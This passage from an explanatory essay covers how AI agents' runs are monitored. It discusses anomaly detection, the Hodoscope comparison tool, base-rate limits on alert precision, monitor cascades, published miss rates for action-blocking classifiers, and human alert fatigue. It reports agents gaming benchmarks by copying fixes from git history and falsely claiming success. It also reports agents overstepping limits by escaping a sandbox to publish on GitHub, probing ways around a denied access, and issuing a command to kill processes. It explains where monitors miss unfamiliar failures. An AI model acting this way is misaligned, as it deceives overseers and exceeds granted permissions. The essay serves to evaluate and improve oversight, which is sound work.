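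Much of this also applies to AI agents. A coding agent writes new scripts and runs into new errors all day, so harmless new events are constant. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) reports that standard anomaly methods applied to agents' runs reached an F1 score of at most 0.69. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. On a test set with equal numbers of good and bad runs, a detector that flags every run scores 0.67. Advani's own detector, which learns whether a sequence of steps suits the task, scored 0.88 to 0.94 on balanced sets, although some of the test failures were synthetic.

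Unlike network operators, agent developers can run several models on the same task, or one model on several sets of tasks, and use each group of runs as a baseline for normal behavior in the others. Such comparisons already help AI judges. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) gave judges 517 runs that spanned 54 kinds of cheating on coding tasks. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced with newer models, detected 45% of the cheating when it read each run alone and 63% when it could compare runs.

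### How Hodoscope compares groups of runs

In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) built a search tool around such comparisons. It finds actions that are unusually common in one group of runs and shows them to a person, who judges whether they are bad. In a shorter account, *hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision* (2026), they explain that they left this judgement to people because AI monitors often accepted an agent's sophisticated excuses for cheating.

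Zhong and colleagues take their motivating example from SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix real bugs in open-source software. Some agents had run git log, a command that lists a project's past changes, and copied the official fix from the history. The researchers showed one such action to Claude Opus 4.6 and asked whether anything about it was suspicious. The model rated it harmless, calling it "a routine investigation step". When they described the known exploit and asked again, the model flagged the action immediately.

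This evidence is anecdotal, since it covers only one action and one model. The model's first answer was also defensible, because programmers run git log constantly, and here it was cheating only because the people who set up the test had left the answers in the history. Once the model had the description, it might have flagged innocent uses of the command as well, and the researchers don't report checking for that. Still, the judge needed a fact about the test that nobody knew when the cheating began.

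Hodoscope splits each run into single actions, such as one command or one edit. An AI model summarizes each action in two short lines about what the agent did and why. The summaries leave out file names and other project details, so that reading part of a source file produces much the same summary in any project. An embedding model then converts each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers, with similar summaries getting similar numbers. A method called t-SNE turns each list into a point on a two-dimensional map, where actions with the same purpose tend to lie close together.

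The tool then compares how densely each group of runs fills each part of the map. For a group $g$ and a point $p$ on the map, the density difference is

$$\Delta_g(p) = \hat{f}_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} \hat{f}_{g'}(p)$$

where $\hat{f}_g(p)$ is the estimated density of group $g$'s actions around $p$, and $K$ is the number of groups. In words, it is the group's own density minus the average density of the other groups.

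Suppose three models have densities of 0.30, 0.02 and 0.04 in the region for browsing old versions of the code. The second and third models average 0.03, so the difference for the first is 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27, and the region appears red on its map. In the region for running tests, all three might have a density of about 0.5. The difference there is close to zero, so the reviewer can skip that region.

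A reviewer can explore the map by clicking on points or work through a ranked list. The list begins with the action in the most distinctive spot. After that, the tool repeatedly adds the action with the highest value of

$$\text{score}(i) = w\big(\Delta_g(x_i)\big) \times \min_{j \in S} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert$$

Here $x_i$ is the action's position on the map, $S$ is the set of actions already on the list, and the weight $w$ grows with the density difference. The second factor is the distance to the nearest action on the list, which keeps the list from filling up with copies of one behaviour.

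### The Commit0 discovery and the reading saved

Commit0 is a benchmark that gives an agent a real software project with most of the code removed and asks it to write the missing parts. Zhong and colleagues compared the runs of 15 models and noticed a cluster of git-history commands that was far more common in the runs of one model, MiniMax-M2.5. They read a few of these actions and found that the agent had searched the project's history for the original code and copied it. The agent could do this because of a previously unknown flaw in the set-up, which removed the code from the working copy but left it in the history.

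OpenHands, which runs a public ranking of coding models, closed the loophole by giving agents a copy of each project without its history. Neubig (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index*, published the results of running the tests again:

| Model | Score before | Score after | Runtime before | Runtime after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
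| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

The result for MiniMax-M2.5 is convincing because the model lost more than half its score and took almost four times as long. The smaller drops for the other four models are weaker evidence. Every score is a multiple of one sixteenth, which suggests that the test had 16 tasks and that each of these four models solved two fewer after the shortcut was gone. A model could solve two fewer tasks on a second attempt by chance, and DeepSeek's model got faster without the shortcut.

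The other two trials were rediscoveries of known cheating. One used the git-history exploit on SWE-bench, with runs by a model called iQuest-Coder. The other used ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. For each trial, Zhong and colleagues measured how many actions a reviewer would read, up to and including the first clear case of cheating:

| Trial | Share of actions that were clear cheating | Actions read in random order | Actions read in Hodoscope's order |
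|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 17.3% | 6 | 1 |
| SWE-bench | 3.3% | 29 | 3 |
| ImpossibleBench | 1.1% | 91 | 4 |

The tool therefore cuts the number of actions a reviewer checks before finding the behaviour by a factor of 6 to 23. The figures for random picking are about what one would expect, since behaviour that makes up 1.1% of actions should turn up about once in every 90. The tool is more useful when the behaviour is rarer. On Commit0, a reviewer picking actions at random would have found the cheating after six actions, only a few later than with the tool.

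The comparison between groups mattered most on ImpossibleBench, where removing it moved the first clear case from position 4 to position 62. Results on Commit0 and SWE-bench hardly changed without it, because the cheating there formed a dense cluster within its own group and could be found by looking for dense clusters alone. Removing the summaries had a larger effect on SWE-bench, moving the first case from position 3 to position 31. Older and cheaper AI models did the summarising and embedding about as well. With the default models, processing 11,855 actions cost about $35, or roughly $3,000 per million actions.

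These figures assume that the reviewer recognises cheating on sight, because a hit was any action that matched a fixed pattern. The first 20 actions on the list contained an average of 1.2 clear cases on ImpossibleBench and 1.3 on SWE-bench, so a reviewer who failed to recognise the first might not see another. In the case studies, the reviewers were the researchers, who study this kind of cheating, and people with less experience would probably have needed longer.

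Once a person has found a new kind of failure, a monitor can look for it. Zhong and colleagues took six examples of cheating from Hodoscope's clusters on ImpossibleBench and added them to the prompts of four AI judges. They measured the judges' performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad run gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

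| Judge | AUROC without examples | AUROC with examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The examples helped the two weakest judges but hurt the best one, GPT-5.4-mini, whose recall fell from 86% to 58% at a false positive rate of 5%. The researchers suggest that the examples tied it too closely to particular patterns and limited its broader reasoning. They tried only one set of six examples, and a different set might have done less harm. The strong result without examples may also partly reflect the original prompt, which already told the judges that changing the tests is always cheating.

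### Where comparison stops working

The results depend on which groups someone chooses to compare. If every model has the same bad habit to the same degree, the density difference between models is zero and the habit does not stand out. Comparing different groups may then help. For example, comparing agents' runs from late in training with earlier ones might have revealed the rise in unauthorised communication that OpenAI found only after the Hugging Face breach, even if all the agents late in training behaved alike.

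Hodoscope would probably have been less useful for Anthropic's first three incidents, which involved only six runs. Zhong and colleagues warn that behaviour confined to a few runs may not form a visible cluster. Their trials all concerned cheating on benchmarks, where agents face similar tasks and the same shortcut works repeatedly. Tasks vary far more in everyday use, and a harmful action may happen only once.

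Distinctive behaviour is also often harmless, such as when one model debugs differently from others. The semantic gap that Sommer and Paxson described therefore remains, but the analyst can now click on a point and read what the agent did, which is much easier than interpreting an odd pattern in network traffic.

### Failures that leave a run looking normal

Signatures, anomaly detectors and group comparisons mostly depend on something the agent did, but an agent can also fail by leaving something out. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied such omissions in simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. In one failed run, the agent looked up the customer's details and then passed the conversation to a human without making the reservation change that the task required. The transcript contained no error and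 ended politely, as a successful run can.

Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs to find out how many contained a harmful step, checking after each step whether the correct result was still possible. Only 66 runs, or 11.1%, contained a step that made it impossible. In the others, the agent could still have done the job when it stopped. The share depends heavily on the setting. With the same agent, it was 36% for the airline and 2% for the shop, and it was 87% for a different agent on a telecom support benchmark.

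They then tested several detectors on 660 runs, 64 of which had succeeded. They compared the detectors with structural baselines, which measure simple features of a run's shape, such as its length, and ignore what the agent wrote or did.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Verdict of an AI judge (Mistral-Small-24B) | 0.43 |
| Difference in wording from successful runs | 0.55 |
| Unusual sequences of tools | 0.62 |
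| Length of the transcript | 0.64 |
| Repeated actions or text | 0.67 |
| Number of steps | 0.72 |
| Difference in the agent's internal signals from successful runs | 0.79 |

Counting the agent's steps worked better than every other method except reading its internal signals. The repetition detector's score of 0.67 might have looked like a modest success without that baseline. An agent that gives up early is unlikely to repeat itself, and the detector's check for repeated tool calls found none in nearly three quarters of the failed runs.

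The judge called 99% of the runs failures, including nearly all the successful ones. The table scores it more generously, by how much probability it gave to "failure", and it still did no better than guessing. The judge was a mid-sized model with a single prompt, so a current frontier model might do much better. But judging these runs from the transcript is hard, because success depended on the final state of the company's database.

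The best detector is an anomaly detector that measures how far the agent model's internal activations at each step are from the average over successful runs, then scores the run by its most unusual step. It needs no labelled failures, but it does need access to the model's internals and enough successful runs for comparison. On runs where no tool reported an error, its AUROC fell to 0.62. If 1% of all runs are failures and the detector flags 10% of good runs, only 6% of its alerts are real failures. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using it to rank runs for human review.

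Some tools also try to identify the step where a run went wrong, so that reviewers know where to look. On three of the test sets, a rule that always picked the last step was right for 67% to 96% of failures. It did so well because an omission has no harmful step, so labellers mark the point where the agent gave up, which is usually at or near the end. On failures with a harmful step that replay could confirm, the same rule did little better than chance. A tool can therefore score highly on such a test without helping reviewers find the action that did the damage.

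Naagarajan and Streif could tell which runs had failed because the benchmark specifies the correct final database for every task. A developer can check real work in a similar way by comparing the result with what the customer asked for, which exposes an omission even when the transcript looks fine. This is practical for a refund or a booking, but much harder for a request like "clean up old branches", where the programmer may not have decided exactly what the result should be.

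## False alarms and the number of alerts people can read

In the customer-service tests, about nine runs in ten were failures. Harmful runs are probably far rarer in everyday use, so a monitor's precision would be lower there.

### Precision when bad runs are rare

Take a collection of $N$ runs with a base rate of $b$, and a monitor with recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$. The collection contains $bN$ bad runs, and the monitor flags $rbN$ of them. It also contains $(1-b)N$ harmless runs, and the monitor flags $f(1-b)N$ of those. Dividing the true alerts by all the alerts gives the precision, and $N$ cancels:

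$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence.

Suppose a developer has 10 million runs, 10 of which are bad. Its monitor catches 90% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the good ones. Both rates would look excellent in a test report.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
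| Bad runs | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless runs | about 10,000 | about 9,990,000 | 9,999,990 |

Only 9 of about 10,009 alerts are true, so precision is about 0.09%. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each alert would need more than 800 hours to read them all.

An alert still raises the probability that a run is bad from one in a million to about one in 1,100. That is an increase of roughly $r/f$, or 900-fold, but the probability remains low because so few runs are bad. Better recall would barely help here, since perfect recall would add only one true alert. Halving the false positive rate would remove 5,000 false ones.

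Precision measured on a test set can therefore be misleading. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tests detectors of "false success", where an agent reports completing a task it failed. A simple detector based on word frequencies flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs. It found 72% of the false successes, and half of its alerts were correct. The best AI judge found only 13% with the same number of alerts. Holding the number of alerts equal makes the comparison fair, but the figures imply that about 7% of all runs were false successes. If only one run in a million were a false success, and the word-frequency detector kept the same recall and false positive rate, about one in 75,000 of its alerts would be correct.

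### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this reasoning to computer security. Its example is a small network that logs a million records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each affecting about ten records, so about two records in every 100,000 belong to an attack.

If the detector catches every attack and has a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms are real. Lowering the detection rate to 70% reduces that share only to 58%. Raising the false alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 reduces the share to about 2%, even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor is a system's ability to suppress false alarms.

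Several detectors that researchers had tested by then had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. Some signature detectors came close to the required performance, but in the largest test, detection rates fell sharply for attacks that were new to the detectors.

The arithmetic still holds, and the example of 10 million runs is harder than Axelsson's because its base rate is twenty times lower. Axelsson also expected logs to grow faster than attacks, which would make the problem worse over time. That seems to fit AI agents, whose harmless output has grown enormously.

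Axelsson assumed that a single security officer, probably with other duties, would have to deal with the alarms. That assumption fits agent monitoring less well, because another AI model can now read an alert first. A developer can therefore accept low precision in an early check if the later checks are good.

The example also assumed a steady base rate. Agents' failures can come in clusters, as they did when more than a thousand agents used the message board during the Hugging Face breach. If one run in a hundred is bad in a particular evaluation, the monitor in the example has a precision of about 90%. Someone who sees several alerts from the same evaluation should therefore take them much more seriously than they would based on the average precision.

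*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies that set a waiting time before the response, as an alternative to acting on every alarm. Waiting may be sensible when a second signal would add information, but an agent can do a lot of damage in the meantime.

### Cutting the queue to 500

Most AI monitors give each run a suspicion score, and the developer chooses a threshold above which a run becomes an alert. Suppose that the team in the example can read 500 alerts. If recall somehow stayed at 90%, the queue would have room for 9 true alerts and 491 false ones, so the required false positive rate is

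$$f = \frac{491}{9{,}999{,}990} \approx 0.005\%$$

Even if the monitor flagged only one harmless run in 20,000, a rate twenty times lower than before, only 1.8% of its alerts would be true. For half of them to be true, it could flag only about one harmless run in a million.

However, recall would fall below 90%, because a higher threshold also excludes some bad runs from the alerts. It excludes more of the kinds that score low, which often include unfamiliar failures because the monitor's rules, examples and prompts describe other kinds of failure.

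To see the size of the effect, suppose that nine of the ten bad runs are of familiar kinds and one is unfamiliar. Suppose also that the scores of harmless, familiar and unfamiliar runs each follow a bell curve of the same width, with the unfamiliar curve lying between the other two. With invented but plausible positions for the curves, the results are:

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
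| False positive rate | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| False alerts | 10,000 | 491 |
| Recall on familiar failures | 95% | 80% |
| Recall on unfamiliar failures | 46% | 19% |

At the higher threshold, the monitor misses about one in six of the familiar failures it used to catch, and three in five of the unfamiliar ones. Some unfamiliar failures are blatant enough to be flagged at any threshold. But a team that tunes its monitor until there are few enough alerts to read will tend to lose the unanticipated failures first, and the drop in alerts will look like an improvement.

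The same calculation shows why good benchmark results may not carry over to real use. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, point out that misuse is rare in the real world but common in a benchmark designed to study it. They therefore avoid the F1 score, which depends on the base rate, and report recall with the false positive rate held below 10%. This is better practice, but a 10% rate on 10 million runs would still mean about a million false alerts.

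Their best monitors reached an AUROC of 0.99 on one kind of attack. If the scores of good and bad runs follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with that AUROC has a recall of about 98% at a false positive rate of 10%. Recall falls to 58% at a rate of 0.1%, and to 27% at the 0.005% needed for a queue of 500. Real scores may not follow bell curves, so a developer has to measure recall at the threshold it will use.

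Sometimes no threshold makes the queue of alerts short enough to read. Pramod and colleagues have their monitors score suspicion from 1 to 10. If such a monitor gives 3,000 harmless runs a 10, the team has to read all 3,000 or choose among them in some other way. Pramod and colleagues average several scores for each run, which breaks some ties, but not those among runs that score 10 every time.

### What a second stage can and cannot do

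Anthropic's reviewers can read about 50 transcripts a week, so a single monitor that sent alerts directly to them would need a false positive rate of one in a million or lower. Developers instead use cascades, in which a cheap first stage reads every run and passes a few to a slower, more expensive second stage.

A cascade, in which a crude review selects runs for a thorough one, can save a lot of money. Suppose a thorough AI review costs $1 a run and a crude one costs 1 cent. Thoroughly reviewing 10 million runs would cost $10 million. If the crude review screens them all and passes on 2%, the total is $300,000, with $100,000 for the first stage and $200,000 for the second. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a cascade whose first stage runs on every token, or fragment of text, that the model generates. OpenAI estimates that the whole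 system uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

A run has to get through both stages to become an alert, so the rates multiply:

$$r = r_1 \times r_2 \qquad\qquad f = f_1 \times f_2$$

Here $r_2$ and $f_2$ are the second stage's recall and false positive rate on the runs that the first stage passes to it. If each stage had a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the 10 million runs would yield about 8 true alerts and 10 false ones. Actual results would probably be worse, because the harmless runs that look bad to the first stage are often confusing, and many will look bad to the second stage too.

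The second stage can't recover what the first discarded. Because $r_2$ is at most 1, $r$ is at most $r_1$. If the first stage forwards 95% of familiar failures but only 20% of unfamiliar ones, even a perfect investigator in the second stage will find at most 20% of the unfamiliar ones. Giving the investigator a better model or more time won't raise that limit. To find more of them, the developer has to improve the first stage, lower its threshold, or forward some low-scoring runs. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts discarded about 98% of them in its first pass, so its later stages couldn't find any failures in those.

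According to the published figures for Claude Code's auto mode, the quick first pass caught 93.4% of the dangerous commands in the test, so the two stages together could not have caught more than that. The second stage cleared about 95% of the false alarms, but it also let through about 11% of the dangerous commands that reached it.

Later filters can also discard attacks that the monitors correctly flagged. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a summary from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag transcripts of attacks made up for testing. Anthropic does not report how many of those transcripts pass the later filters and reach a person. The share flagged is only an upper limit on the share that a person sees.

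### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI published figures from a monitor working on real traffic. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor used GPT-5.4 Thinking to review the full record of each coding session, including the agent's reasoning, within 30 minutes of the session ending. It covered 99.9% of the traffic. In five months it reviewed tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of which OpenAI staff triggered by deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for conduct such as coherent scheming.

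About 1,000 alerts in five months is roughly seven a day, few enough for people to read. On a cautious estimate of 20 million runs in total, the monitor raised a moderate alert on about one run in 20,000. Even if every alert had been false, the false positive rate for moderate alerts would have been about 0.005%, the rate needed for the queue of 500. OpenAI had evidently solved the problem of too many alerts, at least for moderate and severe cases.

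The number of alerts doesn't show a monitor's recall, because a monitor that missed most bad runs would also raise few alerts. The absence of top-level alerts is reassuring only to the extent that the monitor would have recognised cases that warranted them. With 90% recall for such cases, it would have had only a 1% chance of missing both if there were two, but with 10% recall it would have had a 5% chance of missing all of them even if there were 28. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in open-ended real traffic.

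The alerts were useful. In one case, an agent that was denied access tried several ways around the restriction before giving up and finding a permitted approach. OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to the wording of its own instructions and changed them, which made similar incidents rarer but did not end them.

OpenAI's October 2026 account of its newer, layered system lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, red-teaming, and audits of current traffic. Of these, only an audit that includes runs with low scores could show what the monitor misses in ordinary use.

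### Why employee reports don't measure recall

OpenAI also said in March that its monitor had flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others that nobody had reported. That is a recall of 100% only on the cases that employees noticed.

Suppose 100 runs are bad, 20 of them obviously and 80 subtly. Employees report 10 of the obvious ones and none of the subtle ones. The monitor flags all 20 obvious runs and 8 of the subtle ones. It therefore flags every reported case, but its recall is 28%.

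Employee reports would give a fair estimate of the monitor's recall if employees were as likely to notice bad runs that are hard for the monitor to detect as ones that are easy. That is unlikely, since a deleted database, for example, is easy for both to detect. GovAI writes that the result "tells us little if employees only catch obvious cases of misbehavior". A small number of reports also makes the estimate imprecise. Even if employees noticed bad runs at random, a monitor that flagged all five of five reported runs would have a record compatible with a recall as low as 55%.

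Failing this test would have revealed a case that a person could spot but the monitor missed, whereas passing it only rules out a very bad monitor. The extra cases that the monitor found are better evidence of its value because they show that it outperformed employee reports alone, though they don't show how many cases both missed.

GovAI recommends that companies report what fraction of synthetic attacks the pipeline sends to human reviewers, and what fraction of those the reviewers escalate. This would test the pipeline on cases that employees had no part in choosing. But someone still has to think of the attacks, and GovAI warns that the estimates are informative only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

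### Published error rates for monitors that block actions

More detailed error rates exist for the monitors that check single actions before they run. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-review, OpenAI's counterpart to auto mode, which uses a separate agent to approve or deny actions that would go outside the coding agent's sandbox. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test of auto mode with much worse results than Anthropic's own.

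| Monitor | Test | Bad actions missed | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 52 real cases of overreach | 17% | |
| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | |
| Auto mode | 10,000 real actions | | 0.4% |
| Auto mode | Outside test, 253 actions | 81% | 19.8% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic cases of overreach | 9.7% | |
| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% | |
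| Auto-review | Real requests that users had approved | | 0.9% |

(In a prompt injection, text in a web page or file hijacks the agent with instructions of its own.)

The miss rate depends heavily on who chose the cases. Auto mode missed real cases at three times the rate of synthetic ones, although with only 52 real cases, the miss rate on them could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. The synthetic test was probably easier because an obvious theft of data leaves no doubt about whether the user agreed.

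The definition of a bad action can matter as much. Auto-review's 0.7% miss rate covers three categories of prompt injection: running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading files to outsiders. When Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and data tampering, the miss rate rose fourteenfold, to 9.8%. They say most of the additional misses were not serious enough to block, and that their researchers often agreed with the monitor's decisions.

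Anthropic's August account of auto mode gives some evidence on how well its classifier catches unfamiliar attacks. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier against them. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement therefore extended beyond the attacks Apollo had shared, but Apollo also produced the unseen attacks, so they may have resembled the shared ones. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

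In the outside test that BestHub describes, Claude Code worked through 128 scenarios based on four routine jobs, including branch cleanup and restarting a service. Only 160 of its 253 actions reached the classifier, because auto mode lets some kinds of action through unchecked. The published rates imply that 51 of the 142 bad actions never reached it. A perfect classifier would therefore have caught 64% of the bad actions, and the real one caught 27, or 19%.

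Its precision was 55%, no better than picking actions at random, since 56% of all the actions in the test were bad. The scenarios deliberately varied how clearly the user had asked for the action, and the labels came from an AI judge with some human checking, so the 81% miss rate in this test is a poor estimate of the everyday rate. The result is still a reason not to rely on the 17% figure when instructions are vague.

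False positive rates also depend on what a developer counts. In Trębacz and colleagues' snapshot of Auto-review, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and went unreviewed. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven, or 1% of the reviewed actions and 0.07% of all actions. The 0.9% in the table is not quite a false positive rate either, because it treats every request that a user approved as harmless, and users approve nearly everything.

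False positive rates per action also have to be converted to rates per run before they can be used to estimate how many runs people will need to review. At a false positive rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 26 harmless checked actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one false denial. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included a denial, and offers this as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". False alarms alone could produce a rate that high, so judging the claim requires knowing how many of the denials were correct.

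Even a correct flag may come too late. Pramod and colleagues count a flag only if it falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the action that completes the harm. In one of their examples, the agent sends stolen passwords to an attacker at message 68, so a flag at message 71 would not count. All of their monitors, including ones that scored well on ordinary recall, did poorly by this measure when an attacker had split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces.

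OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work unaided for very long periods. In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then published them on GitHub. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reads the whole run as it develops and can pause the session. To test the new safeguards, OpenAI reran the model in a small set of environments where it had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity.

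OpenAI gives no percentages. A replayed agent may also behave differently from the original, so the right denominator is the number of bad actions in the replays, not in the original incidents. The severity ratings are debatable too. In one case, the monitor failed to stop a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on a machine. The command timed out before it took effect, so the actual harm was low, but the command could have been destructive.

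The replays also included only environments with known misbehaviour, so they couldn't measure how often the monitor would interrupt harmless work. OpenAI describes the monitor's first version as deliberately conservative and says it has since tuned it to interrupt less. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access, but it has not published the tuned version's recall.

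## What human reviewers miss

A short queue of alerts helps only if the people who read it recognise the true ones. False alarms take up reviewers' time and may make reviewers worse at judging the true alerts. Pistillo and colleagues found no public test of the people who review AI agents' work, so most of the evidence comes from computer security and experiments on attention.

### How security teams read alerts

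A security operations centre, or SOC, is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. Software collects logs and alerts from firewalls, antivirus programs and other tools. Junior analysts triage the alerts, deciding which ones deserve an investigation. More experienced analysts investigate those, and a third group hunts for attacks that triggered no alert.

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven security operations centers (SOCs) about how analysts triage alarms. Analysts mostly compare the alarm with what they know about the network. One team spent time on a flood of unusual traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool nobody had told them about.

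The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate. Other interviewees objected to calling most of these alarms false. They called them benign triggers, meaning that the tool correctly detects what it was built to detect but the activity is legitimate. One SOC had a customer who sold a piece of furniture listed as a "drop table", which is also a database command that attackers use. Every sale set off an alarm for a database attack, and the team couldn't switch the rule off because it also caught real attacks.

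Reviewers of AI agents probably see many alerts set off by harmless activity, such as network scans during hacking tests. A reviewer who has closed fifty of these has correctly learned that they are usually harmless, but will close the fifty-first out of habit, when the agent is scanning something it shouldn't, as OpenAI's agents were on 27 June.

Analysts also respond to incentives. Some SOCs judge them by how many cases they close, which rewards quick dismissals. Firms that monitor other companies' networks can have the opposite problem, because their analysts fear missing something and pass nearly everything on to the customer, who then has to do the triage.

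A true alert can also go unanswered after one team passes it to another. In 2013 attackers installed software on the network of the American retailer Target to steal customers' card data. A detection tool raised an alarm, and analysts in Bangalore passed it to a second team in Minneapolis, which took no action. The tool could have deleted the malicious file automatically, but Target's staff had turned that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues say turning it off is common, because teams that see many false alarms don't trust a tool to act alone.

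### How much of alert fatigue is measured

Reviewers become less careful with alerts when most prove false or trivial, a problem called alert fatigue. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reports that analysts cope by suppressing whole categories of alert, skimming for those marked severe, and trusting the tool's severity score too much.

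Ndichu and colleagues propose three measures of the problem: the share of alerts that nobody reviews, the false positive rate, and the fall in analysts' accuracy since the start of a shift. Only the fall in accuracy shows that people are reviewing alerts less well, since a long backlog could simply mean that the team is too small. Their evidence for this fall is analysts' own impressions and practitioners' reports. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. This is more direct evidence, although the testers were not security analysts.

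The industry surveys often quoted on alert fatigue may be accurate records of opinion, but they don't measure how many attacks tired analysts missed. Vectra AI's *Alert fatigue explained*, a page by a company that sells detection software, cites one survey in which 73% of security teams named false positives as their main detection problem, and another report that 46% of alerts were false. Security Magazine reports a survey in which 62% of respondents said alert fatigue had contributed to staff turnover.

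The 46% also looks odd next to data from a working SOC. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 115 million alerts logged over four years and linked only about 0.01% of daily alerts to true attacks. Both figures could be right, because an alert about a failed attack or a benign trigger is neither a false alarm in the strict sense nor a sign of a successful attack. Anyone quoting a "false positive" figure for agent monitoring should say which of these kinds of alert they counted.

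Two small studies disagree about how much false positives matter. In an interview study, Kokulu and colleagues found that SOC staff did not consider them a significant problem. In a later survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 14 of 20 respondents agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and 12 agreed that the number of alerts is overwhelming. Both studies report what people believe about their own work.

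The best evidence on what analysts actually do comes from *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026). Twelve full-time analysts had 30 minutes to decide which alarms were real in six cases from their own SOC. They used their usual tools and had to explain each decision.

| Cases | Decisions | Correct | Wrong or blank |
|---|---|---|---|
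| Four false alarms | 48 | 41 (85%) | 7 |
| Two real threats | 24 | 19 (79%) | 5 |
| All six | 72 | 60 (83%) | 12 |

Of the five failures on real threats, four were wrong dismissals and one was a blank answer. These professionals were working on their own systems and still dismissed one real threat in six. Everyday performance could be worse, since a third of the cases were real threats, a far higher share than an analyst normally sees. It could also be better, because they had only five minutes per case and could not consult colleagues.

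Participants correctly explained only 22 of their 60 correct decisions. Many complained that information was missing when it was in the logs or the company's database of devices. The best performers checked several sources against each other. Experience and confidence didn't predict good explanations. One of the weakest participants concluded that everything was fine because an action had been prevented. That would be a bad habit when reviewing agents, because a blocked attempt to leave the sandbox may be the only warning before a successful one.

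### Rare targets

Low precision could reduce a reviewer's accuracy even without fatigue. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for a target. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

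Researchers have since found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners, who look for very rare targets. Breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that miss rates in practice have reached 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Rarity can't be the whole reason, because tumours can be faint and people hide weapons.

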